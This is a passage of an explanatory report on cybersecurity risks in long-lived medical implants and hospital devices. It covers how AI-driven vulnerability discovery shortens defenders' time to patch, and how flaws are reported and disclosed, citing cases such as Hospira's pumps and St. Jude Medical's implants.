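# Security flaws in long-lived medical implants and hospital devices when AI speeds up their discovery

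## How implants and hospital devices are connected, and how long they stay in use

Pacemakers, insulin pumps, infusion pumps and patient monitors all contain software, and most of them exchange data with other equipment by radio or over a hospital network. Like all software, it contains mistakes, some of which would let an outsider read a patient's data, stop a device or alter the treatment it gives. Patients and hospitals often keep the devices for more than ten years, and makers correct the software slowly, partly because a bad correction can hurt someone. AI systems now find security flaws in software far faster than human specialists did. Makers and hospitals therefore face a growing list of known flaws in equipment that they cannot change quickly.

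A *flaw*, or vulnerability, is a weakness in software, hardware or a communication link that could let someone misuse a device. An *exploit* is working code, or a procedure, that uses a flaw; many flaws never get one. *Firmware* is the built-in software that runs a device's basic functions. A *patch* is a software change that removes a flaw, and in a pacemaker it can mean changing the firmware that controls the patient's heartbeat.

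### The devices

A pacemaker is a sealed generator, containing a battery and electronics, that a surgeon usually places under the skin near the collarbone. Most models have one or more wires, called leads, that run into the heart. The pacemaker senses the heartbeat and supplies a small electrical pulse when the heart is too slow. An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) does the same and can also shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. A CRT-D is an ICD that also coordinates the two sides of a failing heart. *Remote Monitoring of CIEDs* (Lappegård and Moe, 2021) reports that surgeons implant one to two million heart devices worldwide each year. Neurostimulators have a similar design but send their pulses to the brain, the spinal cord or a nerve to treat conditions such as tremor and chronic pain.

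An insulin pump sits outside the body and delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin. It often connects to other devices by radio. In Medtronic's MiniMed 600 series, the pump exchanges data with a glucose sensor, a blood glucose meter and a USB stick for uploading records. In September 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned of a flaw in that radio link. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page, someone nearby could have made the pump deliver too much or too little insulin, but only while the patient was pairing it with another component.

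Hospital infusion pumps deliver drugs and fluids into a vein at a set rate, and many receive their tables of safe doses over the hospital network. Patient monitors display heartbeat, blood pressure and temperature, usually both at the bedside and at a central station. A false or missing reading can lead a nurse to give the wrong treatment or none. Imaging systems such as CT and MRI scanners are large instruments attached to fairly ordinary computers, often running Windows. Large hospital devices can cost $1 million to $2 million to replace, as Alyx Arnett reported in the trade magazine *24x7*, which helps explain why hospitals keep them.

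### From the implant to the clinic

The Norwegian trial *Cost–utility analysis of telemonitoring versus conventional hospital-based follow-up of patients with pacemakers* used pacemakers from the German maker Biotronik. Each patient had a home monitor that collected the implant's data by radio and sent it every night, encrypted, over the mobile phone network to Biotronik's service centre. Computers there analysed the data and ranked any problems by criteria that the patient's doctor had chosen. Clinic staff could read the results on a protected website, and the doctor could receive an email or text message about problems such as a broken lead or a battery running down early.

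Other makers use the same chain with different equipment. Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Consensus Statement*, describe the systems available in Japan. Biotronik's home monitor has to be within two metres of the patient, and Abbott's fixed unit within three. Abbott's system can also work through a smartphone app, and it can pass data on by Wi-Fi, mobile network or analogue phone line. The makers keep Japanese patients' data on servers outside Japan, and clinic staff log in with a user name and password to see it. Nobody watches the data continuously, and Watanabe and colleagues want doctors to tell patients plainly that the service is not for emergencies.

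However, disconnecting implants for safety would delay doctors in detecting some medical problems. In TRUST, a trial of 1,339 ICD patients that Watanabe and colleagues review, doctors learned of rhythm disturbances after a median of one day with remote monitoring, compared with more than thirty days with ordinary clinic visits.

Many patients share the maker's server, and a recent case shows some of what can happen when systems near it are breached. On 25 August 2026 the US maker Boston Scientific discovered an intrusion into its internal computer systems. According to its *Archived update on cybersecurity incident* (2026), implants kept working, clinics could still read and program them, and existing remote monitoring continued, but new home monitors would not activate. A patient who received an ICD that week had a working implant that sent nothing to the clinic. The interruption lasted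 two weeks, until the company announced the repair in *Cardiac Device Remote Monitoring Activation Capability Restored* (2026). According to the same notice, a home monitor can install software updates when it connects, so the maker can patch the monitor without seeing the patient.

### Which links can change treatment

In normal use, data travels only one way, from the implant to the clinic website. To change how a pacemaker paces, a cardiologist needs a *programmer*, a clinic computer that exchanges commands with the implant at close range. On some implants, staff also need the programmer to measure the smallest pulse that still makes the heart beat.

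Doctors can use the website to change which events trigger an alert, although they cannot switch off certain alerts about serious conditions in Biotronik's system. With insertable heart monitors, which record the heart's rhythm but give no treatment, they can also change what the device detects. Clinicians at 23 European centres did so in *Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming*. A wrong alert or detection setting would not affect the heart's pacing but could hide a problem from the clinic.

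In 2019, when *Remote Control of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* appeared, reprogramming a heart implant still required a trained person at the bedside to operate the programmer. Doctors then began to operate the programmer remotely. Kloosterman, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Remote-control Interrogation, Testing, and Reprogramming of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, had a technician carry one to each patient's house, where a doctor controlled it over the internet. Biotronik has since made remote control of the programmer routine. Prasad, Tietz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical experience with remote programming of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, counted 38,943 US sessions between April 2022 and April 2025. In 93% of them, a company representative elsewhere took control of the programmer with the local clinician's permission. The clinician must supply a password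 to open the session and can take back control at any point.

Prasad and colleagues, several of whom work for Biotronik, report no harm to patients, though they did not track dropped connections. The programmer still has to be near the patient, but the safety of a treatment setting now also depends on passwords, remote-access software and a representative's phone or tablet.

Engineers may design a home monitor only to read data from an implant, but a flaw can let it do more. In March 2019, the FDA warned of flaws in a radio technology that Medtronic heart implants used to communicate with both home monitors and the programmers clinicians use to change the implants' settings. When both connections use the same radio system, designers have to separate them in software, which can have flaws. Infusion pumps have less separation because the device connected to the hospital network also doses the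 patient. In 2015, Hospira and an independent researcher confirmed that someone could access the company's Symbiq pump remotely through a hospital's network.

### Service life and support

How long an implant stays in use depends largely on its battery. When the battery runs down, a surgeon replaces the whole generator, so the patient also gets newer electronics and firmware.

Kuroda, Nagashima and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements in BATTERY longevity of cardiac implantable electronic devices from real‐world data*, examined 3,119 device replacements at two Japanese hospitals. In the most recent period they compared, pacemakers had lasted an average of 105 months (nearly nine years), ICDs 89 months and CRT-Ds 68 months. Badertscher, Arnet and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term follow up of single-chamber atrial pacing*, reported a somewhat higher median of 9.5 years for pacemakers, but based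 on only 20 replacements at one Swiss hospital, all of an uncommon type.

Estimates for ICDs vary more. The median battery life was 10.1 years in *Battery Longevity in Modern Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators and Cardiac Resynchronization Therapy‐Defibrillators* and 10.8 years in *“Real-world” analysis of battery longevity of implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, both well above the Japanese average. Part of the gap is probably due to method, because Kuroda and colleagues averaged batteries that had already run out, while the two higher figures come from survival curves, which also count devices still running. Battery life also varies by type of ICD. Among patients who needed a new battery in *Device-Related Complications in Transvenous Versus Subcutaneous Defibrillator Therapy During Long-Term Follow-Up*, the median was 8.3 years for ICDs with leads inside the heart and 6 years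 for ICDs that lie entirely under the skin. Six to eleven years is a fair range for heart implants as a group, so a patient who receives one in 2026 may well carry its electronics into the mid-2030s.

Hospital equipment has no such battery to force its replacement. It often stays in service for 15 years or more, according to *Active Exploitations of an 11-Year-Old Critical Telnetd Vulnerability (CVE-2026-24061)* (2026), a bulletin from Health-ISAC, the health sector's body for sharing security warnings.

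The software in a device is usually supported for less time than the device stays in use, and the support period starts before the hospital buys the device. Microsoft has generally supported each version of Windows for about ten years after its release. Windows 7 came out in 2009, and its regular updates ended in January 2020. A scanner bought in 2014 with Windows 7 would therefore get about six years of regular updates, but the hospital might use it for perhaps fifteen years. Paid extensions and special editions for built-in computers provide longer support, but only if the device's maker chose them.

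WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers, including about 1,200 diagnostic devices, and disrupted 81 hospitals of Britain's National Health Service. Arnett quotes a security engineer who blames imaging and diagnostic systems running Windows XP and Windows 7 without patch support, but only XP was out of support. Microsoft had released a patch for Windows 7 two months before the attack, so those machines were exposed because nobody had installed it.

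Smaller components cause the same problem but are harder to notice. The Health-ISAC bulletin concerned a remote-login program that had contained a serious flaw for 11 years before a researcher reported it in January 2026. Older patient monitors, infusion pumps and laboratory equipment often include such programs, and a hospital may not know which of its devices do. Attackers were already using the flaw when the bulletin came out, although Health-ISAC did not name any medical device they had broken into.

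The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, or IMDRF (2023), defines a *legacy device* as one that nobody can reasonably protect against current threats, whatever its age. Even a new monitor can be a legacy device on the day it arrives. The forum divides a product's life into development, support, limited support and end of support, but a device can become legacy before the last stage. Health-ISAC's *Principles and Practices for the Cybersecurity of Legacy Medical Devices* notes that this can happen at any time, once a method of attack appears that the device's owner cannot block. Faster discovery of flaws can therefore turn a sound device into a legacy one years before the hospital planned to replace it, without any change to the device.

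### Who is responsible for what

The maker designs the device, watches for flaws after selling it and writes the patches. The hospital protects the network and the equipment on it. The FDA holds both responsible for protective measures when a flaw could affect patients, so each may wait for the other to act. Clinicians choose an implant's settings, check it at follow-up and explain its risks to the patient.

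Independent researchers at universities, at security firms or working alone also look for security flaws in medical devices. Two of the FDA's earliest warnings about such flaws, for Hospira infusion pumps in 2015 and St. Jude Medical heart implants in 2017, followed publications by independent researchers.

The FDA decides whether a maker may sell a device in the United States, issues guidance and warns the public. Since March 2023 it has also had authority under Section 524B, which sets security duties for makers of connected devices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) covers flaws in every industry and publishes technical advisories about them. The two agencies often act in sequence. For example, CISA published an advisory on a Fresenius Kabi infusion system on 21 December 2021, and the FDA passed it on to hospitals a day later, adding that about 1,200 pumps would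 need new hardware. The agencies cooperate under a 2018 agreement. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, has urged them to update it, and both agreed, according to Medtech Insight's *Q&A* (2023).

Health-ISAC passes warnings and advice among hospitals and device manufacturers, but it has no authority over anyone. It can act quickly, as in January 2026, when it issued a bulletin eight days after the researcher's report.

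### The record of harm to patients

The FDA's page lists 18 alerts, from June 2013 to January 2025. The agency says it knows of no patient injury or death associated with a cybersecurity incident in any of these cases. It also says it does not know of anyone deliberately targeting a specific device or system in clinical use. The statement was still in place in September 2026.

Newer FDA guidance from February 2026, as reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 cybersecurity guidance*, states that incidents have disabled medical devices and hospital networks and that delayed diagnosis or treatment may harm patients. This is compatible with the earlier statement, because malicious software that spreads through a hospital can disable a scanner without anyone targeting it. The deaths that people have linked to attacks on health services involved outages and delays, not tampering with an implant or pump.

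An attack on an implant would probably look like a fault, which doctors are used to seeing. Of the 199 battery replacements among patients with under-the-skin ICDs in the trial above, 48 were for batteries that ran down too early, all because of a defect that the maker had already announced. In another trial that Watanabe and colleagues review, 10.4% of conventionally monitored patients received shocks they did not need from their ICDs within 27 months. A doctor who sees either problem can explain it without suspecting an attack, and will usually be right.

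Deaths are even harder to interpret, because pacemaker patients are mostly old. In the Swiss group, the median age at implantation was 77. During follow-up, 81 of the 178 patients died, and Badertscher and colleagues list the cause as unknown for 54 of them. Nothing suggests foul play in any of those cases, but with so many causes unknown, the record could not rule it out. The FDA's reporting system does not solve this problem, because every report depends on someone first suspecting the device. Makers, importers and hospitals must report certain injuries and malfunctions, while doctors and patients may choose to.

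The FDA's statement is better evidence against a large attack than against a small one. If hundreds of implants of one model reset themselves or lost their charge in the same week, remote monitoring would notify many clinics, and the maker would see the pattern on its own server. An attack on a single patient might leave no pattern. The 18 alerts also date from years when finding a flaw in an implant or a pump generally took skilled people a lot of time, so the absence of known harm is weak evidence of what will happen once that work takes little time or skill.

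## Finding flaws: from months of expert work to hours of AI search

### Searching by hand

Until recently, finding a flaw in a medical device took so much expert work that few people tried. When Kevin Fu, a computer scientist then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to interest doctors in the question, many hung up on him, according to a *New York Times* article that the University of Washington (2013) excerpted on its website. Fu worked with Tadayoshi Kohno and Daniel Halperin of the University of Washington, and in 2008 their team took control of an ICD in a laboratory.

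The ICD was a Medtronic Maximo that a surgeon had removed from a patient. The model reached the US market in 2003. The researchers could read personal data from its radio signals, change its treatment settings and make it deliver a shock. Halperin told the medical news site HCPLive that the radio link had no cryptographic key, a secret that would let the implant recognise approved equipment.

Reports of the attack's cost differ widely. Popular Science's *Could Your Pacemaker be Hacked?* (2008) put the hardware at more than $30,000. HCPLive described a software radio (a general-purpose radio run by a computer) and less than $1,000 of other electronics. The higher figure probably covers the laboratory equipment the team needed to study the ICD, and the lower one probably covers the transmitter they ended up with. If so, the team spent most of the money on finding the flaw, and someone who already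 knew about it could have repeated the attack cheaply.

The transmitter had to be within inches of the ICD. The researchers proposed defences and stressed that they did not consider such implants inherently dangerous, but they expected the risk to grow. The University of Washington noted in its announcement that implants typically received signals over several feet and that newer technology was extending the distance.

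The 2008 experiment involved one model from one maker. A flaw in a component that many makers share can affect far more devices. In 2020, the security company Forescout's Project Memoria looked for such flaws in TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device exchange data over a network. Makers of pumps, monitors and factory equipment rarely write their own stack. They buy one or use a free one, often without telling their customers which.

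Forescout and its partners found nearly 100 flaws in more than a dozen TCP/IP stacks over 18 months, according to SecurityWeek's *Nearly 100 TCP/IP Stack Vulnerabilities Found During 18-Month Research Project*. The project was unusually productive, and its specialists averaged five or six flaws a month.

### The same kind of search in 90 hours

In November 2026, Forescout published the results of a second search of the same kind of software, this time using AI. The company wanted to see what generally available models could find on a small budget. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system that combined Anthropic's Claude models with existing security tools. It examined ten stacks, seven of which researchers had already studied. Forescout had the source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, for some of the stacks. For others it had only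 the compiled code that devices run, which is very hard for people to read.

The researchers confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them previously unknown. About half of the new ones were rated high or critical in severity. Automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation about 80 more. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports Forescout's estimate that the same work would have taken nine months without AI.

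The nine months come from Project Memoria, whose researchers spent about that long analysing code by hand. For one person working full time, that is roughly 1,500 hours, which would make the 90-hour AI search about 17 times faster. If several people worked on the original project, the saving in labour would be larger. However, the comparison favours the new system, because Project Memoria covered 14 stacks instead of ten, and the 90 hours leave out building the system and preparing environments in which to run the software. The researchers also used records of their earlier investigations to tell the system which kinds of mistake to look for, so some of the speed came from years of human work that Forescout had already paid for.

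That head start matters less for the next search because the company now has a working system it can use on other software. Doing so costs little. According to Pogorelec, the models cost about $1,200 to $2,300 in total, or $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw, not counting the researchers' time.

The system initially produced 362 findings, or 312 after the researchers removed duplicates. After 80 hours of validation, they had confirmed fewer than a third of the 312. AI can now identify possible flaws quickly, but confirming them still takes most of the time, even for professionals.

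Pogorelec reports that some medical devices contain the affected software, but the only products named so far are Siemens building controllers. Until other manufacturers finish checking their products, a hospital cannot tell from these results whether its pumps or monitors have any of the 66 new flaws.

### Mythos Preview and other advanced models

Forescout used models that anyone could buy. Months earlier, Anthropic had given selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that could find unknown flaws and write exploits for them without human help. The security company Palo Alto Networks was among the first to use Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. With them, the company found 75 flaws in its own products, more than seven times its usual monthly number, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026).

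Health-ISAC, working with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, produced the main early assessment of the model for hospitals. Their May 2026 report, summarised in Health-ISAC's *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), concluded that Mythos let people without expertise carry out complex attacks. It compared the danger of misuse with that of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing program that criminals have widely adopted. The summary describes no test on a medical device, so its warning about the health sector is inferred from what the model did with other software.

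Many hospital devices run Windows. In May, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reported that a system of more than 100 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) helped researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows' networking and login software. Four were critical and would let an attacker run software on the machine remotely. Microsoft can patch the versions it still supports, but the older ones on many hospital scanners may share some of the same code.

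Microsoft also tested the system on code in which people had planted 21 flaws. The system found all of them and raised no false alarms. That is far better than the one confirmed flaw out of three suspected at Forescout, but the two tests are hard to compare. People who plant flaws know the answers and choose which kinds to include, while real code may contain kinds they didn't think of.

The case closest to patient care dates from October 2026, when Google announced that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. According to Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, the flaw exposed sensitive personal information and earlier advanced models had missed it. The finding came from a free scanning programme run by Google's security business Wiz. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone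 had patched the flaw. Bruce (2026), in *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*, did not name the software either, although hospital managers were the people most likely to need that information.

Google had good reason to withhold details if the flaw was still unfixed, but without them outsiders cannot judge the finding. The description concerns data and does not suggest that anyone could have changed a patient's treatment. The most useful detail may be that earlier models had missed the flaw. A hospital product that passes an AI search could therefore fail one run with a newer model a few months later.

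Almost all of these results come from companies that gain if customers believe that AI finds flaws quickly and that they need help to keep up. Forescout, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and Google sell security products, and Google and Anthropic sell the AI models. Health-ISAC sells neither, although it depends on its members' interest in threats. The flaw counts are fairly hard to exaggerate, because the maker of the affected software can check each flaw, as Siemens did. Estimates of how long people would have needed to find the flaws, and forecasts of what attackers will do next, are less reliable.

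The number of published flaws has risen at the same time. Forescout (2026), whose review includes connected medical equipment, counted more than 37,000 in the first half of 2026, up 51% on a year earlier. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by October the monthly number had doubled during the year. Neither figure shows how much of the increase came from AI. Markovic also reports that half of the flaws AI discovered could let an attacker run software on someone else's machine, which is among the most serious kinds of flaw. This may be partly because people tend to use expensive new tools on the most dangerous code first.

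### How far this carries over to implants

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a case of an AI system finding a flaw in a pacemaker, an ICD or a neurostimulator. Implants might be harder to search, or few people might have tried. Publication delays might also explain the gap. Researchers who find a flaw in a medical device usually tell the maker first and wait months before publishing, so a flaw that an AI system found in September could easily still be secret.

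Flaws in implants may be harder to find. Makers do not publish the firmware of a pacemaker, so researchers cannot download it as easily as the open-source software that AI systems search most often. But this secrecy protects less than it once did. Part of Forescout's study dealt with compiled software and no source code. In October 2026, the security company Claroty gave an AI agent the task of rediscovering three flaws that its researchers had already found in Danfoss refrigeration controllers. Zaltzman (2026) reports in *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* that the agent took half an hour to get from the controller's firmware to full control of it. The agent was looking for known flaws, which is easier than finding new ones. Even so, once someone obtains a copy of a device's firmware, the lack of source code is no longer much of an obstacle.

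Getting a copy or the device itself is a more serious difficulty. Few people outside the makers and hospitals have an implant to experiment on. The 2008 team needed one that had been inside a patient. Surgeons remove an implant at every battery replacement, so there are many used ones, but hospitals do not normally sell used pacemakers to the public. Infusion pumps and patient monitors are much easier to get because hospitals sell old equipment.

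An AI system can also destroy the hardware it works on. In another Forescout experiment, researchers used Claude to adapt an existing exploit from one model of industrial controller to another. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they succeeded after some hours but left the controller permanently unusable. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* adds that the researchers had to give a lot of guidance and spend more than $500 on model fees, and concludes that such attacks are not yet practical for ordinary criminals. Similar damage might end a study of an implant if the researcher had only one removed ICD, whereas a laboratory can buy another industrial controller.

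The $500 cost is a small barrier and will probably fall. The need for expert guidance is a more interesting limit because it came up with physical equipment and much less with pure software. In April 2026, Forescout found 22 new flaws in small boxes that connect older equipment to modern networks. Forescout's *BRIDGE:BREAK* (2026) argues that finding risks in working environments still requires insight into how devices behave and fail there. Forescout sells such insight, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point applies with some force to medical devices. A mistake in an infusion pump's software may be harmless because a separate safety circuit stops the motor. Another mistake may look trivial in the code but silence an alarm that a nurse relies on. Telling them apart requires knowing how the pump behaves at the bedside, and much of that knowledge is not in the code.

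Another difficulty is the thin public record of security flaws in implants. AI systems have done best where people left good records, as when Forescout could draw on its own detailed investigations of network software. The FDA's 18 security alerts cover devices of every kind, and most give few technical details. An AI system searching an implant's firmware would therefore have fewer examples of past flaws to draw on.

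Short radio range limits attacks on implants more than it limits the search for flaws, because someone with a copy of the firmware can study it from anywhere. To exploit a flaw over the radio link, an attacker must still get close to the patient, and AI doesn't change that. The short range also prevents an attacker from reaching thousands of patients at once through that link. It gives less protection where an implant's data passes through other equipment, because the home monitor, the phone app and the maker's server can all be reached from farther away.

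That other equipment will probably be searched with AI first. A home monitor contains a fairly ordinary small computer with network software, perhaps including a stack like those Forescout examined. The pacemaker usually has no such stack because it exchanges data only with nearby equipment by radio. A programmer is also a computer, and company representatives increasingly operate programmers over the internet. Flaws in any of this equipment could expose data or hide an alert, and flaws in a programmer could also affect treatment.

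Some implants themselves contain shared components. In March 2020, the FDA warned of flaws in Bluetooth chips from several manufacturers and said that pacemakers, neurostimulators and insulin pumps might contain the chips. University researchers had found the flaws by examining the chips, without a pacemaker. An AI system could do the same, and its user might not know at first that the component was inside a patient.

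Older and more common components pose the same problem on a larger scale. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal model had found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, the free software behind most server firmware. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the patch, which the company helped to prepare, could take months to reach the machines in use. EDK II's code is public, so many specialists had the chance to read it. Far fewer people have read implant firmware, so it very likely contains old flaws too.

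Makers are in the best position to look for flaws in their devices. Unlike outsiders, they have the source code, the design documents and as many test devices as they need, and they can ask the engineers who built the implant whether a suspicion makes sense. Palo Alto Networks had similar advantages when it found its 75 flaws, which were in its own products. If pacemaker makers run such searches, they could find many flaws before anyone else does. They would then have to patch them, which is slow for implants, and patients would hear of the flaws only when the patches arrived.

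The AI results therefore carry over well to hospital equipment that runs Windows or common network software, and fairly well to home monitors and programmers. Extending them to the firmware that paces the heart is a reasonable analogy, given what AI systems have done with compiled code, but no published experiment has tested it.

### From publication to first attack

Once someone publishes a flaw, attackers can use it on any unpatched device. How quickly they do so matters a great deal to hospitals, which may need months to update a fleet of pumps.

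VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, identified 884 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in 2025. About 29% of them were attacked on or before the day they were published, compared with about 24% in 2024. Even a hospital that installed every patch on the day it came out would have been too late for that 29%. Still, attackers ignore most of the tens of thousands of flaws published each year, and those they choose are mostly in widely used office and network software.

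No full-year figure for 2026 exists yet. One case from that year is the remote-login flaw described in Health-ISAC's January bulletin, which attackers were exploiting within eight days of the researcher's report. Nobody has linked that speed to AI, and attackers have often moved quickly on flaws that are easy to exploit.

Security companies say that AI is shortening the interval further. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, writes that the "patch window has collapsed", but gives no figures and recommends one of the company's products as the remedy. It does make a sound argument that an attacker who has a patch does not need the most advanced model to work out what it repairs, because the patch shows where the flaw was. Claroty's half-hour result with the refrigeration controllers is consistent with this, since that agent was also working on flaws people had already found.

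Claroty ran its test because attackers had just disrupted refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, and the targets included Danfoss equipment. Claroty had published its findings on Danfoss controllers earlier in the year. Zaltzman says nobody has confirmed how the attackers got in, so any link between the findings and the attack is unconfirmed.

This interval can't be measured for implants and insulin pumps, because the FDA knows of no deliberate attack on a specific device in clinical use. The figures for other software are still relevant to hospital equipment that runs the same software. Attackers who learned of the remote-login flaw in January 2026 could try it on a patient monitor running the affected program as well as on a server, and the monitor's owner may not have known the program was there.

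### Did the tools spread as predicted?

In a May 2026 report, Health-ISAC predicted that AI models that discover flaws would spread across the internet by mid to late 2026, through unrestricted releases or open-source versions. It also cited a projection that Chinese companies would match Mythos within six to twelve months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. Palo Alto Networks estimated, also in May, that attackers would broadly have such capabilities within three to five months, or by mid-October at the latest.

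By late 2026, a person with a modest budget could buy a useful part of the flaw-finding ability that had seemed exceptional in the spring. TechInformed reports that when Forescout first tested AI models, 55% failed at basic flaw-finding tasks and 93% failed to produce an exploit. When Forescout repeated the tests a year later, every model completed the flaw-finding tasks, and half produced working exploits without complicated instructions. Then, in the November study of network stacks, models on general sale found 66 previously unreported flaws. Pogorelec notes that attackers could use the same approach.

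The prediction that models would be released without restrictions looks less accurate for the strongest ones. Google first gave selected defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon without the usual limits on security work, and planned to release a version with those limits to paying customers later. Such limits slow misuse but don't stop it, because a request to find flaws in a product looks much the same whether it comes from the manufacturer or an attacker. It will be months before the projection about Chinese companies can be judged.

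It is harder to tell whether attackers broadly have these abilities, since criminals do not publish their methods. Palo Alto Networks' deadline passed in October with no known AI-assisted attack on an implant or a pump. That is somewhat reassuring, but a lack of skill was only one of the things holding attackers back. They also rarely had a motive to target individual patients, since criminals who want ransom money can already get it by locking a hospital's ordinary computers.

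The November flaw in server firmware is a better guide to how much time defenders have. It had gone unreported for 18 years before models at Google and Anthropic independently found it, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Both companies wanted it repaired, but a third party with a comparable model could have found it in the same months and told nobody. A maker that learns of a flaw from one researcher can no longer assume that it has years before someone else finds it.

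## Reporting a flaw and coordinating its disclosure

Makers, government agencies and most researchers favour *coordinated disclosure*, in which someone who finds a flaw in a pacemaker or an infusion pump tells the maker privately, and both publish once a patch or safety advice is ready. The agreed period of silence before publication is called an *embargo*. It protects patients only while nobody else knows about the flaw, which is harder to count on now that many people can search the same software with AI.

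### From the first report to the public notice

Someone who finds a flaw reports it to the maker's security team, or to CISA if the maker has no such team or does not answer. A useful report names the model and software version, gives a way to reproduce the problem and explains what harm it could do. Finders most often neglect the explanation of harm, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), which covers reports of flaws in the programming language PHP.

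No law gives finders a deadline. Many follow the practice of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products. The team gives a maker 90 days to release a patch and, if the patch arrives in time, waits another 30 days before publishing the details.

Next, the maker tries to confirm the flaw. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) recommends replying quickly, even when there is nothing substantial to say, and suggests two weeks as a reasonable time for a first assessment. That advice is for volunteers who maintain free software. A pump maker has paid engineers, but they need to test the report on a real pump and ask clinicians whether the problem could hurt anyone. The maker then has to decide whether the problem is a security flaw or a fault it can tolerate, and finders often disagree with the decision.

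CISA can mediate between a researcher who reports a flaw and the device's maker. Under its disclosure policy, it may publish the flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, even if no patch exists, if the maker does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable schedule. The FDA judges the danger to patients. Its nonbinding 2016 guidance on devices already in use asks makers to tell customers about a flaw with an unacceptable risk within 30 days of learning of it, and to reduce the risk to an acceptable level within 60. CISA could therefore publish an advisory about an unresponsive maker's device before the FDA's 60-day period ends.

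The finder's hardest decision is whether to publish a flaw when the maker is slow to fix it. Publishing shows attackers where to look, possibly months before a patch arrives. Staying silent leaves hospitals unable to protect themselves against anyone who has found the flaw independently, and it removes the maker's main reason to hurry. The choice depends largely on what the device's owner could do with the information. A hospital can disconnect a pump from its network and program it by hand, but a patient can do very little about a flaw in an implant. The finder can also disclose that the flaw exists and give some protective advice while withholding the technical details.

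If all goes well, CISA and the maker agree on the text of an advisory and publish it together. The FDA adds its own alert when it judges the risk to patients serious enough. On 8 March 2022, for example, both agencies published warnings about Axeda, a remote-support program that several makers had built into their devices.

The FDA rarely issues alerts. Its list shows no more than three in any year from 2013 to January 2025, and none in 2014, 2016, 2023 or 2024. CISA publishes many more medical advisories, so a hospital that watches only for FDA alerts will miss most published flaws.

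Five of the FDA's 18 alerts concerned components that many device makers use. The component's maker has to contact the device makers, who then have to check their products before they can tell hospitals anything definite. When the FDA warned of a flaw in the logging program Log4j in December 2021, attackers were already exploiting it in other industries, and the agency could only ask device makers to find out whether their products were affected.

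### Telling patients

Advisories are usually of little use to patients. The Health Sector Coordinating Council (2023) notes that they have traditionally been written for security specialists, and that healthcare workers often lack the knowledge to translate them.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA outlines 7 best practices for communicating cyber vulnerabilities to patients*, the FDA's *Best Practices for Communicating Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities to Patients* (2021) recommends using plain language, telling patients as quickly as possible, and explaining the risk and what they can do about it. If they can do nothing, it recommends telling them that. The FDA says on its website that the document is not guidance and creates no regulatory expectations, so makers don't have to follow it.

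An early warning may be unclear, because in the first days the maker may not know which models have the flaw or how dangerous it is. The advice can also differ between devices. In March 2019 the FDA told patients with certain Medtronic heart implants to keep using them as intended. Three months later it told users of some older Medtronic insulin pumps to replace them. The pump users could act on that advice, but the heart patients had to accept a known flaw in a device inside their bodies. A doctor may need to explain to such patients why removing the implant would be more dangerous.

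The FDA concedes that informing patients of every flaw may not be possible. If an AI search found forty flaws in one pacemaker, sending forty letters would probably frighten some patients and lead others to stop reading them. A manufacturer would do better to group the flaws by what the patient needs to do, although waiting to complete a group would delay warning patients about its most urgent flaw.

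### Hospira: publication before a fix

In May 2014 the security researcher Billy Rios told the US Department of Homeland Security about flaws in Hospira's LifeCare PCA pumps, which deliver painkillers. CISA, which now handles such reports, did not yet exist. A year later, hospitals still had no patch. Another researcher, Jeremy Richards, independently examined one of the pumps and published his findings in the spring of 2015 without coordinating with Hospira.

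The FDA warned hospitals on 13 May 2015. According to the FDA's list, the agency and Hospira became aware of the flaws after an independent researcher released information about them. This is hard to reconcile with Rios's report the year before. The FDA may have meant only the details that Richards published, or the earlier report may not have reached the agency.

On 31 July, after Hospira and a researcher confirmed that someone could reach the company's Symbiq pump through a hospital network, the FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using that model. The agency had never before given such advice because of a security flaw. Hospira had already stopped selling the Symbiq for other reasons, so waiting for a patch made little sense.

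Publication clearly sped up the official response, and the FDA knows of no patient harmed as a result. It was still risky because hospitals using the LifeCare pumps learned of the flaws at the same time as any attacker. Two people found flaws in the same pump within about a year, without AI and without working together, so Hospira's silence would have protected patients only if nobody else had examined the pump after Richards.

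### St. Jude Medical: findings for a short seller

MedSec, a small security firm, spent many months studying heart implants and concluded that those from St. Jude Medical were poorly protected. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that specialises in short selling, or betting that a company's share price will fall. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude, and MedSec's payment depended partly on the profit. Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August 2016, and St. Jude's shares closed about 5% lower that day.

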